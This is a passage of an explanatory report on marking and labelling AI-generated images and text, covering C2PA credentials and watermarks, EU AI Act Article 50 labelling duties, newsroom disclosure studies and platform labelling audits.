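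Matching is statistical, so it can miss a picture or find the wrong one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each manifest so that people can compare it with the picture. Other companies can build a reader for a watermark only if its method is published, but publication also lets attackers work out how to remove the watermark. Adobe published one of its methods, TrustMark, which therefore protects against accidental loss of the record but not deliberate removal. Validators also have to query every registered watermarking system in turn. IPTC describes a possible shortcut, in which a simple open watermark identifies which company's system to query.

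A file's watermark and manifest can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with a valid manifest asserting human authorship and a watermark that identified the same pixels as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither considers the other's result. A platform that reads only manifests would tell its users that a person made the picture. For a reviewer who looks at both, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a disagreement as a concrete reason to investigate.

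### The security dispute

Some critics think C2PA's supporters promise too much. "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security", a commentary from the research organisation RAND cited in the consultancy Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, warns that provenance systems may not deliver the security people expect. Rubinlake still recommends pilots, for example in newsrooms, provided that organisations state in writing what provenance does and does not prove.

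*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed technical analysis of the C2PA specifications, the programs that check credentials and the conformance programme. It concludes that C2PA fails to meet even its own two security goals, detecting tampering with the credentials and with the covered parts of the file. The team came from the US National Security Agency, the firm Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

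Stolen or misused keys are one weakness of Content Credentials. After a researcher showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one well-known validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

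The team also found that someone could replace a file's trusted timestamp without detection. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, they could change a photograph's recorded location because the phone stored it in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. Credentials also expired, so a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's specification, however, describes an ordinary signed photograph whose manifest would remain valid indefinitely.

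C2PA says that the conformance programme holds products to strict technical and security requirements and that its administrators vet the products. Golaszewski and colleagues counter that certification relies largely on applicants' self-reporting and does not examine the product's source code or behaviour. Responding to criticism of the specification itself, IPTC said in July 2026 that recent versions had fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. It added that American standards experts and the intelligence agencies of five countries had reviewed the underlying technology.

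IPTC's reply covers only part of the criticism. The critics agree that the cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA put it together. They say version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Supporters don't present credentials as sufficient either. Ibrahim (2026), who works for Truepic, concedes in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that authentication is not a complete solution, and Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* reports that no single method can prevent digital deception.

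The flaws matter less for AI disclosure than for proving that a photograph is genuine. A fraudster gains from making a fake look like a signed photograph, as in the Nikon case, but has little reason to forge a statement that AI made something. In the town hall example there is no attacker, and ordinary file handling does far more damage than a forged timestamp would. However, the team also found that different validators sometimes gave contradictory answers about whether AI had generated the same picture, which does affect AI disclosure directly.

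### The privacy objection

A record of how someone made a picture can also reveal who made it. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt in August 2026, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because foreign distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative reporters anonymously. The footage might identify her, even though she never used AI. Rules that spread C2PA to disclose AI use could therefore also expose people who didn't use AI.

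C2PA responds that the system is opt-in. Its specification strongly encourages developers to let creators control what goes into the record, and allows sensitive details to be redacted later. IPTC likewise notes that nobody has to enter identifying data. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that the companies building the products could override these protections. IPTC says many tools don't yet support redaction well, so it advises publishers to strip old manifests. Filmmakers also have little choice if their distributors insist on the software.

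Anonymity and proof of origin also conflict at a more basic level. A consultant quoted by IPTC suggests that creators identify themselves privately to a news organisation, which then signs the material under its own name. That would help the filmmaker if she found an organisation she trusted, but it would do less for someone who posts evidence directly to a social network.

The World Privacy Forum also worries that people will distrust a picture because it has no credential. IPTC, however, hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. C2PA acknowledges in its own analysis of possible harms that the technology could contribute to a loss of control over personal information and to the enforced suppression of speech. Metawatch found no credential in 99.8% of the images it sampled. While credentials are that rare, treating their absence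 as suspicious would cast doubt on nearly all honest photographs. The inference would make sense only if most cameras, phones and websites kept credentials, and people who had good reasons to remove them would then stand out.

### Who has to keep the record

The AI Act makes company B mark the town hall picture, but B loses control of the manifest once the freelancer saves the file. The manifest then survives only if the freelancer's editor, the charity's export software, the newspaper's publishing system and platform E all preserve it. Newspaper D may need to do little more than change a setting, because most content delivery networks let customers keep metadata, though it would also have to sign each resized copy. Requiring charity C, whose designer may never have heard of C2PA, to preserve the manifest would amount to requiring it to buy particular software. If any one of them drops the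 manifest and no watermark links to a stored copy, everyone who receives the file afterwards knows as little about its origin as if B had never signed it.

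## Labelling by those who use AI and those who publish

A short caption would tell newspaper D's readers that AI made or altered the picture, even if every manifest and watermark had been lost along the way. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires roughly this of deployers. They must disclose, in a form people can see or hear, that AI made or altered a deep fake, and they must do the same for some AI-written text.

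Company B's mark doesn't fulfil this duty, however well it works. The European Commission's Guidelines require a disclosure that people can perceive without taking any steps to find it, so an invisible watermark is not enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss makes the same point in its advice to companies. A charity that used Google's Gemini, which watermarks its images, must give its readers the same label as a charity whose tool adds no watermark.

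### When a picture needs a label

The Act's definition of a "deep fake" extends well beyond faked statements by politicians. It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" loosely to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of an invented person counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls this approach strict in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

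Charity C's picture can be a deep fake if it could mislead the people C can expect to see it, even though C only intends to raise money for flood defences. C has to consider the picture's message, its setting and what those people expect, and it can't assume they are all average adults. If children or elderly people are likely to see the appeal, the picture may qualify if some of them would think the flood was real. Photorealism makes a picture more likely to qualify but isn't decisive.

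C would be taking a legal risk if it relied on its caption instead of adding a few words to disclose the use of AI. The caption is its best defence, because a careful reader would understand from "What the next storm could do" that the flood hasn't happened, and the Commission accepts that context can stop a picture from misleading. For example, the Commission does not consider it a deep fake when a television presenter walks through mountains in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers. But viewers can see that the glacier animation is an illustration, whereas the flooded town hall looks like a photograph, and people skimming an appeal don't always read captions.

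Small edits usually need no label. The Commission's examples are colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background, though it warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic picture may need one. Under the provider's duty, however, removing an object normally requires a mark, so a press photograph from which an AI tool erased a passer-by could need a mark but no label. Advertisers can show a real car in an AI-made landscape without a label as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car, but they must label the picture if AI makes the product look better than it is.

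The Act has a lighter rule for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer still has to disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under the Commission's Code of Practice, a website can place the label beside the video instead of on it, and a gallery or cinema can put it in a leaflet or on the entrance ticket. The lighter rule covers a film with a digital replica of a dead actor and an image that obviously mocks a politician, but not a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media. Many films need no label because they contain no deep fake, such as those that show real actors in front of an AI-made prairie.

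The freelancer's creative choices about the town hall, such as the height of the water and the colour of the sky, probably don't help C. The Commission interprets the lighter rule strictly, and when content both informs and entertains, the informative side prevails. An appeal about flood risk is mostly informative, so C would have to use an ordinary label.

### When a text needs a label

The duty applies to text only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and many other subjects that people might debate. The duty covers an AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision, a storm warning that AI wrote for a weather institute's social media profile, and a listed company's AI-altered report to investors. It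 doesn't cover fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions, or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see.

Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 need neither a label nor a mark. For text, the date of publication counts, so an article that AI wrote in July 2026 needs a label if it was published that September.

A deployer can also leave the label off text if a person has properly reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption does not cover deep fakes, so if D's picture desk generates an image of a flooded town hall, D must label it even if editors have approved it.

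### What the label must look like

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable and to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. This applies to each person separately, so a label on C's appeal does not inform D's reader, who has never seen it. The Commission rules out notices that people easily miss, such as those in the terms of use or behind layers of menus. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) adds examples from web design, including a barely visible icon and a label that flashes up for a second. It also advises against the sparkle symbol, because many companies use it for AI features and people may not realise it refers to the content in front of them.

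The deployer section of the Code of Practice turns these principles into instructions:

| Content | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| Image | On the image itself, or in an overlay that seems to be on it, where nothing else covers it, such as the top right corner |
| Video | At the start, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible |
| Audio | A short spoken notice at the start, with a visual label as well if there is a screen |
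| Text | Above the text, near the headline, or in the publication details at the beginning |

Repeating the label during a video informs people who tune in late and makes it more likely that a screenshot or clip will include the label.

The main element of a visual label must be the letters "AI" in capitals, except where national language law requires another abbreviation. The Commission offers free icons with these letters. One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version leaves room for the deployer's own wording. The town hall picture would need the "generated" icon if the freelancer made it from a prompt, and the "modified" icon if AI added the water to a real photograph. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, the "generated" icon is for content that AI created without human editorial control. That description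 fits text better than pictures, since choosing a picture is itself a form of editorial control and a person nearly always does it.

In tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when a word such as "modified" accompanied the letters. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports the same finding for the basic icon. The icons are optional, and Smashing Magazine quotes the Commission's warning that using one "does not establish legal compliance by itself". An icon in the wrong place is still a breach. According to the Code, even a well-placed icon only tells people about AI's role in the content, not how trustworthy the content is.

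### The test of authority

Who has to add the label depends on who has "authority" over the AI system. The Commission takes this to mean responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, including what happens to its output. Authority doesn't require technical control, so the person who types the prompts may have none, and a company can have it even if none of its managers has ever opened the tool.

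According to the Commission, a journalist or designer who uses AI on an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer, so the duty falls on the employer. A company also remains the deployer if it brings in a freelancer to operate the AI on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. But a company that only orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. The agency would then normally be the deployer.

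The town hall picture could fall under any of these cases, depending on how it came about:

| How the picture came about | Who has to label it |
|---|---|
| A member of C's staff generated it at work | Charity C |
| C told the freelancer to use AI and approved the drafts | Charity C |
| C ordered a picture of the town hall under water and left the method to the freelancer | The freelancer |
| D's picture desk generated it | Newspaper D |
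| D copied it from C's appeal | Whoever had to label it for C, but not D |
| A resident generated it for fun and posted it | Nobody |

The freelancer in the second row might also be a deployer. The Guidelines expressly exempt employees from separate responsibility but don't expressly exempt freelancers. They also treat freelance work as professional, so the exception for personal use wouldn't apply.

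The hard case is between the second and third rows. Suppose the freelancer mentions that AI would be quicker and C replies "fine". C has arguably decided whether to use AI, but it has hardly controlled how. The Guidelines don't settle this, and authorities could reasonably go either way. The test also discourages C from asking about the freelancer's methods, because the less it asks, the more it resembles the company that merely ordered an advertisement, and the less likely it is to owe a label. But C needs that information to write the caption.

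The labelling duty covers deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as such a case. On that reading, the Sri Lankan operators of the fake Australian news page could owe labels under EU law, though a national authority seems unlikely to collect a fine from them.

### Two gaps

The resident in the last row doesn't have to label anything, because private people are not deployers. The Commission explicitly applies this to individuals who make deep fakes and spread them on social media. The duty depends on the person's activity, not the size of the audience. Someone who regularly earns money from posts is acting professionally and has to label a deep fake of a flood even if only fifty people see it, while a teenager with no such income doesn't, even if two million people see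 it.

The reasons for this exemption are that authorities could not supervise everyone who makes a joke picture of a neighbour, and that other laws still apply to private people who cause harm with a fake. B must also mark the resident's picture as it would any other. But the Act exempts the best-informed person in the chain, and many of the images that mislead people online probably come from accounts like this one.

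Article 50 has a different gap for publishers that reprint AI content. D had no authority over the freelancer's use of AI, so D is not a deployer. Neither are broadcasters that only transmit other people's content or hosting services such as platform E. The Commission encourages such companies to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but it attaches no liability under the Act if they don't. Under Article 50, D could crop a correct label out of the picture to fit the column and print it.

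D may have duties under other laws and professional codes. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that might have to label a private person's deep fake when showing it in a programme. Those duties vary by country, and some codes bind only the outlets that accept them.

The gaps can also combine so that nobody in the chain owes the reader a label under Article 50, as when the resident's picture spreads on social media and D prints it as a photograph of a flood. D's name makes the picture more convincing than it was on the resident's own account. D is easy to find and speaks directly to readers, so it would pass several of the tests for assigning a duty. The main argument for leaving D out is that it may honestly not know the picture was made with AI. That is a good reason not to punish honest mistakes, but a weaker reason to let D remove an existing label.

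### Keeping the label on

Contracts are meant to fill part of the second gap. The Commission expects deployers in long production and distribution chains to take proportionate measures so that the label reaches their intended or foreseeable audience, and suggests contractual conditions with distributors. The Code encourages signatories to work with publishers, platforms and retailers to preserve the label, but only on a best-efforts basis. William Fry advises companies to use their contracts to restrict the removal of marks or labels.

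For the town hall picture, this might take two contracts. The freelancer's agreement with C would state that AI made the picture and require C to keep the label. C's reuse terms would require newspapers to print the label and to impose the same condition on anyone they pass the picture to. C would be wise to include that condition if it sends the picture to newsrooms in a press release, because it can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen newspaper readers.

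Contracts bind only those who agree to them. D's editor may copy the picture from C's website without reading any terms, and a stranger who copies it from D won't have read them. Small charities also rarely sue newspapers for cropping out a label. Putting the label inside the picture, as the Code prefers, is probably more useful than any contract clause, because D can't lose it just by dropping a caption and would have to crop it out, deliberately or carelessly. Someone determined to remove the label still could.

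### The editorial exemption

Newspapers publish a lot of text on matters of public interest, so the exemption for reviewed text is the part of Article 50(4) that affects them most. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes the rule as tying disclosure to how a newsroom organises oversight and responsibility.

To qualify for the exemption, a text must meet two conditions. First, it must have undergone human review or editorial control. For the Commission, review means that somebody with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checked the facts. Editorial control means that an editor with the power to change or reject the text has used that power on substantive grounds. Spelling corrections, automated checks and quick approval by someone who barely read the text are not enough. Second,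 a person or company must bear ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the public must be able to find out who it is and how to contact them.

The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A newspaper whose website automatically adds an AI summary to each finished article would therefore have to label the summary or have someone check it. The Commission lists reviewed AI translations among the texts that qualify for the exemption, which suggests that an unreviewed translation on a public-interest topic needs a label, even though the translation tool need not mark its output.

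The reasoning behind the exemption is roughly that readers need a warning about AI text because it may contain unchecked errors. A competent reviewer reduces that danger to about the level of ordinary journalism, and readers can hold a responsible publisher to account if an error still gets through. On this reasoning, readers no longer need to know that AI wrote the first draft.

The claim about reviewers depends on how well they do the job. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran newspaper articles through an AI detector and then checked facts in some of them. They found invented claims in 41% of the checked articles that the detector classed as AI-generated, and such claims were 8.2 times as likely there as in articles it classed as human-written. The newspapers had publishers who were legally responsible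 for them, so either nobody reviewed the articles properly or the review didn't work. Article 50 would not exempt an unchecked article, but readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article has been checked.

Authorities may also struggle to tell whether a text was properly reviewed. Paul, Weiss says the exemption requires documented workflows, not just an assertion that somebody reviewed the text. The Code lets established media companies rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must describe their arrangements and name whoever is responsible, but they don't have to record each review. An inspector who asked months later whether anybody had fact-checked a particular article might have little to go on except the editor's memory.

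Responsibility supports the argument less than it first seems to. Newspapers were already answerable for everything they printed, whoever or whatever wrote it. But requiring a company or charity with no editor to publish a responsible contact is an improvement. In both cases, readers can complain only about errors they notice, and a label might make them read more carefully.

The main dispute is whether readers still need to know about AI use after a proper review. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that readers consistently want disclosure when AI does most of the work under some human oversight, whether or not they think AI affects accuracy. Russell and colleagues cite surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 76% of Americans attached great importance to knowing whether a text was AI-generated. Readers may also care who chose the words for reasons that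 fact-checking doesn't address, such as a preference for supporting human writers.

Publishers reply that AI has become too ordinary to label. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) followed four Norwegian news organisations during the 2025 parliamentary election campaign. Dagbladet's AI manager said the newspaper had stopped labelling stories made with AI because AI was now "involved in so many parts of the writing process". One of its journalists likened using AI to using the phone. A label on nearly every article would tell readers very little. A short label can also mislead. *More Human or More AI?* cites evidence that readers who see "AI-generated" assume no human was involved, and then believe the headline less. Publishers also fear losing their readers' trust.

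The comparison with the phone goes too far, because a phone doesn't write sentences. The EU rule concerns text that AI writes or alters, so a newsroom could also use AI to transcribe interviews and search documents without bringing its articles under the rule. The complaint about misleading labels is stronger, but it supports better labels more than it supports having none. *More Human or More AI?* reports that a good disclosure should explain how, when and where AI was used. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), a paper on AI disclosure in news, gives a small example in its acknowledgements, which state that Claude drew one figure from the author's descriptions over several rounds of feedback, and that the author reviewed all AI-generated content. Readers learn more from a note like that than from an icon. Publishing one under every article would be tedious, but for articles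 that AI largely wrote, the burden seems modest.

### How often publishers disclose

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4% or so as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all. It flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at the other papers. Articles about the weather were the most likely to be flagged.

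The team then read 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 outlets, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 had one that allowed AI and two had one that banned it.

These results depend on the detector, and some of the team work for the company that makes it. False alarms seem too rare to matter much. At the 0.08% rate that an outside study found, Pangram would wrongly flag about 150 of the 186,507 articles, compared with the roughly 17,000 it did flag. Disagreement between detectors is a bigger worry. The team also ran GPTZero on a balanced set of 1,000 articles, and it agreed with Pangram on 98% of those Pangram labelled human but only 78% of those Pangram labelled AI, perhaps because the two classify mixed texts differently. Even if a fifth of the 200 articles were written by people, about 150 AI-assisted articles would still have lacked a disclosure.

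None of this shows how many articles would breach the EU rule. Article 50 doesn't apply to American papers writing for American readers, and some of the articles may have had a thorough human review, which would exempt even a European paper from labelling them. The pattern is still worrying for the exemption, because AI use was heaviest at small local papers, which are the least likely to have staff to spare for checking facts.

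The Norwegian newsrooms moved away from labels. In January 2025 all four had policies that required clear labels on content made with the help of generative AI. *The GenAI Catch-22* found that by the election campaign that autumn, Dagbladet no longer labelled such stories and VG had replaced its strict rule with a vaguer promise of clear information about how it uses AI. Both papers put a link to general information at the bottom of every article. The broadcasters NRK and TV2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them. None of the four labelled the quizzes that help voters choose a party, although most of the journalists who made them used AI extensively.

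Under the EU rule, a general link at the bottom of the page would not satisfy Article 50(5) for a text that needed a label, and the paper wouldn't need even the link for a reviewed text. European figures from after August 2026 would show which case is more common. On 12 August, the Media and Journalism Research Center announced a study of how European news organisations interpret the rule, what they tell their audiences and what they say they do. It will need those answers from the newsrooms, because counting labels can't show whether anybody checked the articles without them.

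## What platforms do with marks and labels

Once newspaper D has posted its article, platform E holds a copy of the town hall picture. If company B's mark is still in the file, E's software can detect it and E can show its users a notice, even though charity C never wrote a label and D didn't know one was missing. If E does nothing, readers see a picture of a flood with no notice that AI was involved.

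### What EU law expects of platforms

The AI Act doesn't require E to do anything, because a company that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer and is merely encouraged to preserve marks and labels. The European Commission's Guidelines add that labelling such content doesn't make the company a deployer. Without that assurance, E's lawyers might have advised against labelling the picture, in case the label made E responsible for it.

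If E offers a labelling tool that produces a clear notice, a deployer can rely on it to meet the labelling duty towards people who see the content on E. If D's own picture desk had generated the flood image, D could use E's tool for the post but would remain responsible for the disclosure.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with over 45 million average monthly users in the EU, to identify, assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, public health or fundamental rights. Article 35(1) lists measures that a company might take. Point (k) suggests making content much like the AI Act's deep fakes "distinguishable through prominent markings", and also mentions an easy way for users to report such content. Sekwenz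 describes this reporting function as a requirement, but the Commission's Guidelines treat it as optional.

Point (k) applies whatever tool someone used, so it would cover a flood painted into a photograph by hand. It also covers content from private people, so a very large platform may need to consider labelling the resident's fake flood even though the resident has no duty to label it.

Article 35 does not oblige a platform to label any particular picture. The platform's measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, so E could miss the town hall and still comply if its system as a whole was good enough. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) still treats labelling as a clear expectation, because of the documents that accompany the law. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that very large platforms label such content and keep the label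 when users share it again. Signatories of the EU's 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, also promise to warn users about manipulative AI content and to look for it proactively. None of these documents specifies which detection methods a platform should use or how many mistakes it may make.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to enforce their own terms and conditions. If E tells its users to label realistic AI images, it has to enforce that requirement, which gives a cautious company a reason to write a weaker rule.

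A reader who reports the unlabelled picture as illegal content probably can't force E to remove it. Legal scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt that a breach of the AI Act's labelling duty would require a platform to remove content. A label also doesn't protect content that is illegal for another reason, such as a deep fake that infringes copyright.

### How a platform finds out

E can learn about the AI by reading a mark, asking the uploader or running its own detection software.

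Reading a mark requires the least guesswork, but only works if the AI tool added one, the file kept it and E reads the right format. IPTC traced many missing labels to this last condition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all describe their AI images with the same vocabulary, a set of codes for how a picture was made. OpenAI and Google put the code inside a C2PA manifest, though they follow different versions of the specification, while Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata. As of March 2026, platforms also differed in where they looked:

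| Platform | Reads the code in C2PA manifests | Reads the code in ordinary photo metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | No | Yes |
| LinkedIn | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Only OpenAI's simpler version | Yes |
| YouTube | At least OpenAI's version | No |

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the code in both places. This would take little effort and would probably have produced many more labels, though it wouldn't work for files that have lost all their metadata.

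Platforms also sometimes use the data in a mark only internally and show users nothing, Andy Parsons told Indicator in 2025. Parsons works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA. A mark also doesn't show whether the content could mislead anyone. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, points out that C2PA treats a cartoon and a realistic deep fake alike. A platform that wants to label only realistic content therefore needs a person or software to judge how realistic the content is after it finds the mark.

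An upload form can collect facts that software can't detect, but only if the uploader knows them. D got the picture from a charity's website and would leave the box empty in good faith. People who know what they made may still be confused, because platforms have different rules. When Kuipers compared TikTok and YouTube in 2025, only TikTok required a label on clearly unrealistic AI videos. Only eight creators in the study posted on both platforms, and one of them had labels on almost every YouTube video but almost no TikTok videos.

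Detection software can work on files that have no mark, but it misses some AI-made content and flags some genuine content, so the platform has to decide how sure it must be before it labels something. Suppose that 5% of a million uploaded pictures are AI-made, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would correctly label 45,000 pictures and wrongly label 9,500, so about one label in six would be on a genuine picture. These numbers are invented, but any detector can have this problem when most uploads are genuine. Warning labels on COVID-19 content on TikTok had similar errors. In a study cited by Sekwenz, 37.3% of the videos that researchers checked by hand had a warning although their information was harmless, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no warning.

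Readers can also flag suspected AI content. According to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026), LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button to posts on 30 July 2026. The button records readers' impressions, and dull human writing can also seem machine-written.

### Tests with known AI content

To test whether platforms label AI-generated content, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, for an audit released in October 2025. Only 169 of them, or 33%, got a label. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, so the failures can't all be due to poor coordination between companies.

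In Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload.

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably both scored 67% because each failed to read one company's format. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's content but not Google's. If the files came in roughly equal numbers from the three companies, a platform that missed only one company's files would score two thirds. Ordinary engineering could then close much of the gap. Instagram's result is harder to explain, because Instagram missed some of Meta's images even though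 it reads the metadata that Meta uses. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta, Instagram labelled fewer than half of Meta's images.

These tests were easier than real life because the files came from three large companies and nobody had deliberately removed a mark. The town hall picture, by contrast, had passed through the charity's and the newspaper's software before E received it.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test for their September 2026 audit, using output from ten popular AI tools. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. Indicator found considerably lower rates for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, so the platforms may have improved over the summer. But the September audit included X and used different tools. It also counted only uploads with standard signals, so it left out failures caused by missing signals,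 which are common.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that the platforms commonly strip these signals after upload, so when somebody downloads a copy from E and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has fewer signals to check than E had.

### Labels on ordinary posts

Test uploads can't show how many of the AI videos people watch are labeled, or who added the labels. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kuipers collected 12,315 short videos posted since November 2023 with AI-related hashtags such as #ai and #aiart.

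| | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos collected | 6,276 | 6,039 |
| Label from the creator | 35.3% | Not disclosed |
| Label from the platform | 1.5% | Not disclosed |
| Any label | 36.9% | 51.9% |

On TikTok, creators had added about 23 labels for every one that the platform added. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study by the research organisation AI Forensics that found a similar pattern among TikTok accounts run by AI agents. Creators had labelled 30% of those accounts' posts and TikTok 1%.

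YouTube does not disclose who added a label, so its higher share could reflect more diligent creators or better detection. Kuipers found only 25 videos with a label in the player itself. On the other labelled videos, viewers had to expand the description to see the label. A professional deployer who relied on a label hidden in the collapsed description would probably breach Article 50, which requires a notice that people can see without looking for it.

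Kuipers then checked 154 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos from each platform against that platform's own rules. On TikTok, 151 of the 154 labels were appropriate, but 74 of the unlabelled videos should have had one. On YouTube, only 29 unlabelled videos needed a label, but 105 of the labelled ones didn't, nearly always because the content was clearly unrealistic.

Kuipers concludes that TikTok labelled 67% of the videos that needed a label and YouTube 63%. These figures come from samples with equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled videos. When the two groups are weighted by their proportions in the full collection, TikTok's share falls to about 54% and YouTube's rises to about 65%.

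Most of the missing labels on TikTok were harmless, since 85% of the unlabeled videos were clearly unrealistic. The rest included altered footage of real events and realistic scenes that never happened. The study's larger limitation is that its collection contains few creators who were trying to hide their use of AI, because anyone who tags a video #ai has more or less admitted it. One person also did most of the checking, although a second checker agreed with the first reasonably well on an initial sample.

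The September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues examined content closer to the main focus of EU law. They collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using search terms related to AI and to systemic risks, and experts examined 500 of them. The deep fakes that the experts identified in systemic-risk contexts had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled 33% of them.

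The 33% does not count labels from creators, so more of the deep fakes may have had some kind of label. It also excludes fakes that fooled the experts. Platforms probably miss those more often too, so the true share is probably lower.

Even so, all four platforms now add some labels automatically, and they account for a larger share of labels than in earlier audits. As recently as January 2026, a British parliamentary briefing found that X had no specific AI-labelling measures apart from Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. In October, YouTube began to label AI-generated music in its music service and its main app (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

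### What platforms report to the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their decisions to restrict users' content, and the Commission collects these explanations, called statements of reasons, in a public database. Sekwenz filtered the database for "synthetic media" and found about 153 million statements between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in about 129.8 million of them, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) in 19.1 million, and labelling it in only 1.42 million, or 0.9%. Platforms acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, so few cases began with a user report.

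The data can't support the conclusion that platforms delete AI content about 90 times as often as they label it. Sekwenz warns that the category does not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. For example, a platform might have removed an AI-made advertisement because it was a scam. The figures also count statements rather than separate pieces of content, and they exclude labels that platforms never reported. Sekwenz did not check the underlying records.

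The database also mostly covers one company, Meta, whose Facebook, Instagram and Threads account for about 98% of the statements. X supplied most of the rest, with 2.7 million. The low number of labels may therefore reflect how Meta fills in its reports more than how often platforms label AI content.

### Penalties for undisclosed AI

A platform that relies on uploaders to disclose AI use can penalize those who don't. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook must have a label, and that it would limit the reach of content without one. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) notes that realistic video and audio already needed a label, so the requirement is new only for photorealistic still images. Obviously unreal content and minor edits remain exempt. *Meta Signals Major Shift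 Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when Meta detects a breach, it notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new people.

The rule would cover the town hall picture if D posted it on Instagram. Article 50 doesn't require D to label a picture that it merely reprinted, but Meta's rule applies to whoever posts it. D would probably not know that the rule applied, but if Meta detected the AI, D would learn from its notice what everybody earlier in the chain had failed to pass on.

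The penalty will change the behaviour of people who do know only if Meta catches them often enough. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a label reduces a video's views by 10% and getting caught without one reduces them by 80%. A creator who cares only about views would then do better to disclose if Meta catches more than one undisclosed video in eight. In March, Instagram labelled about one in seven of Indicator's test images, barely above that threshold. But creators who get caught can add a label and become eligible for recommendations again, so the real penalty is smaller and Meta would have to catch more of them.

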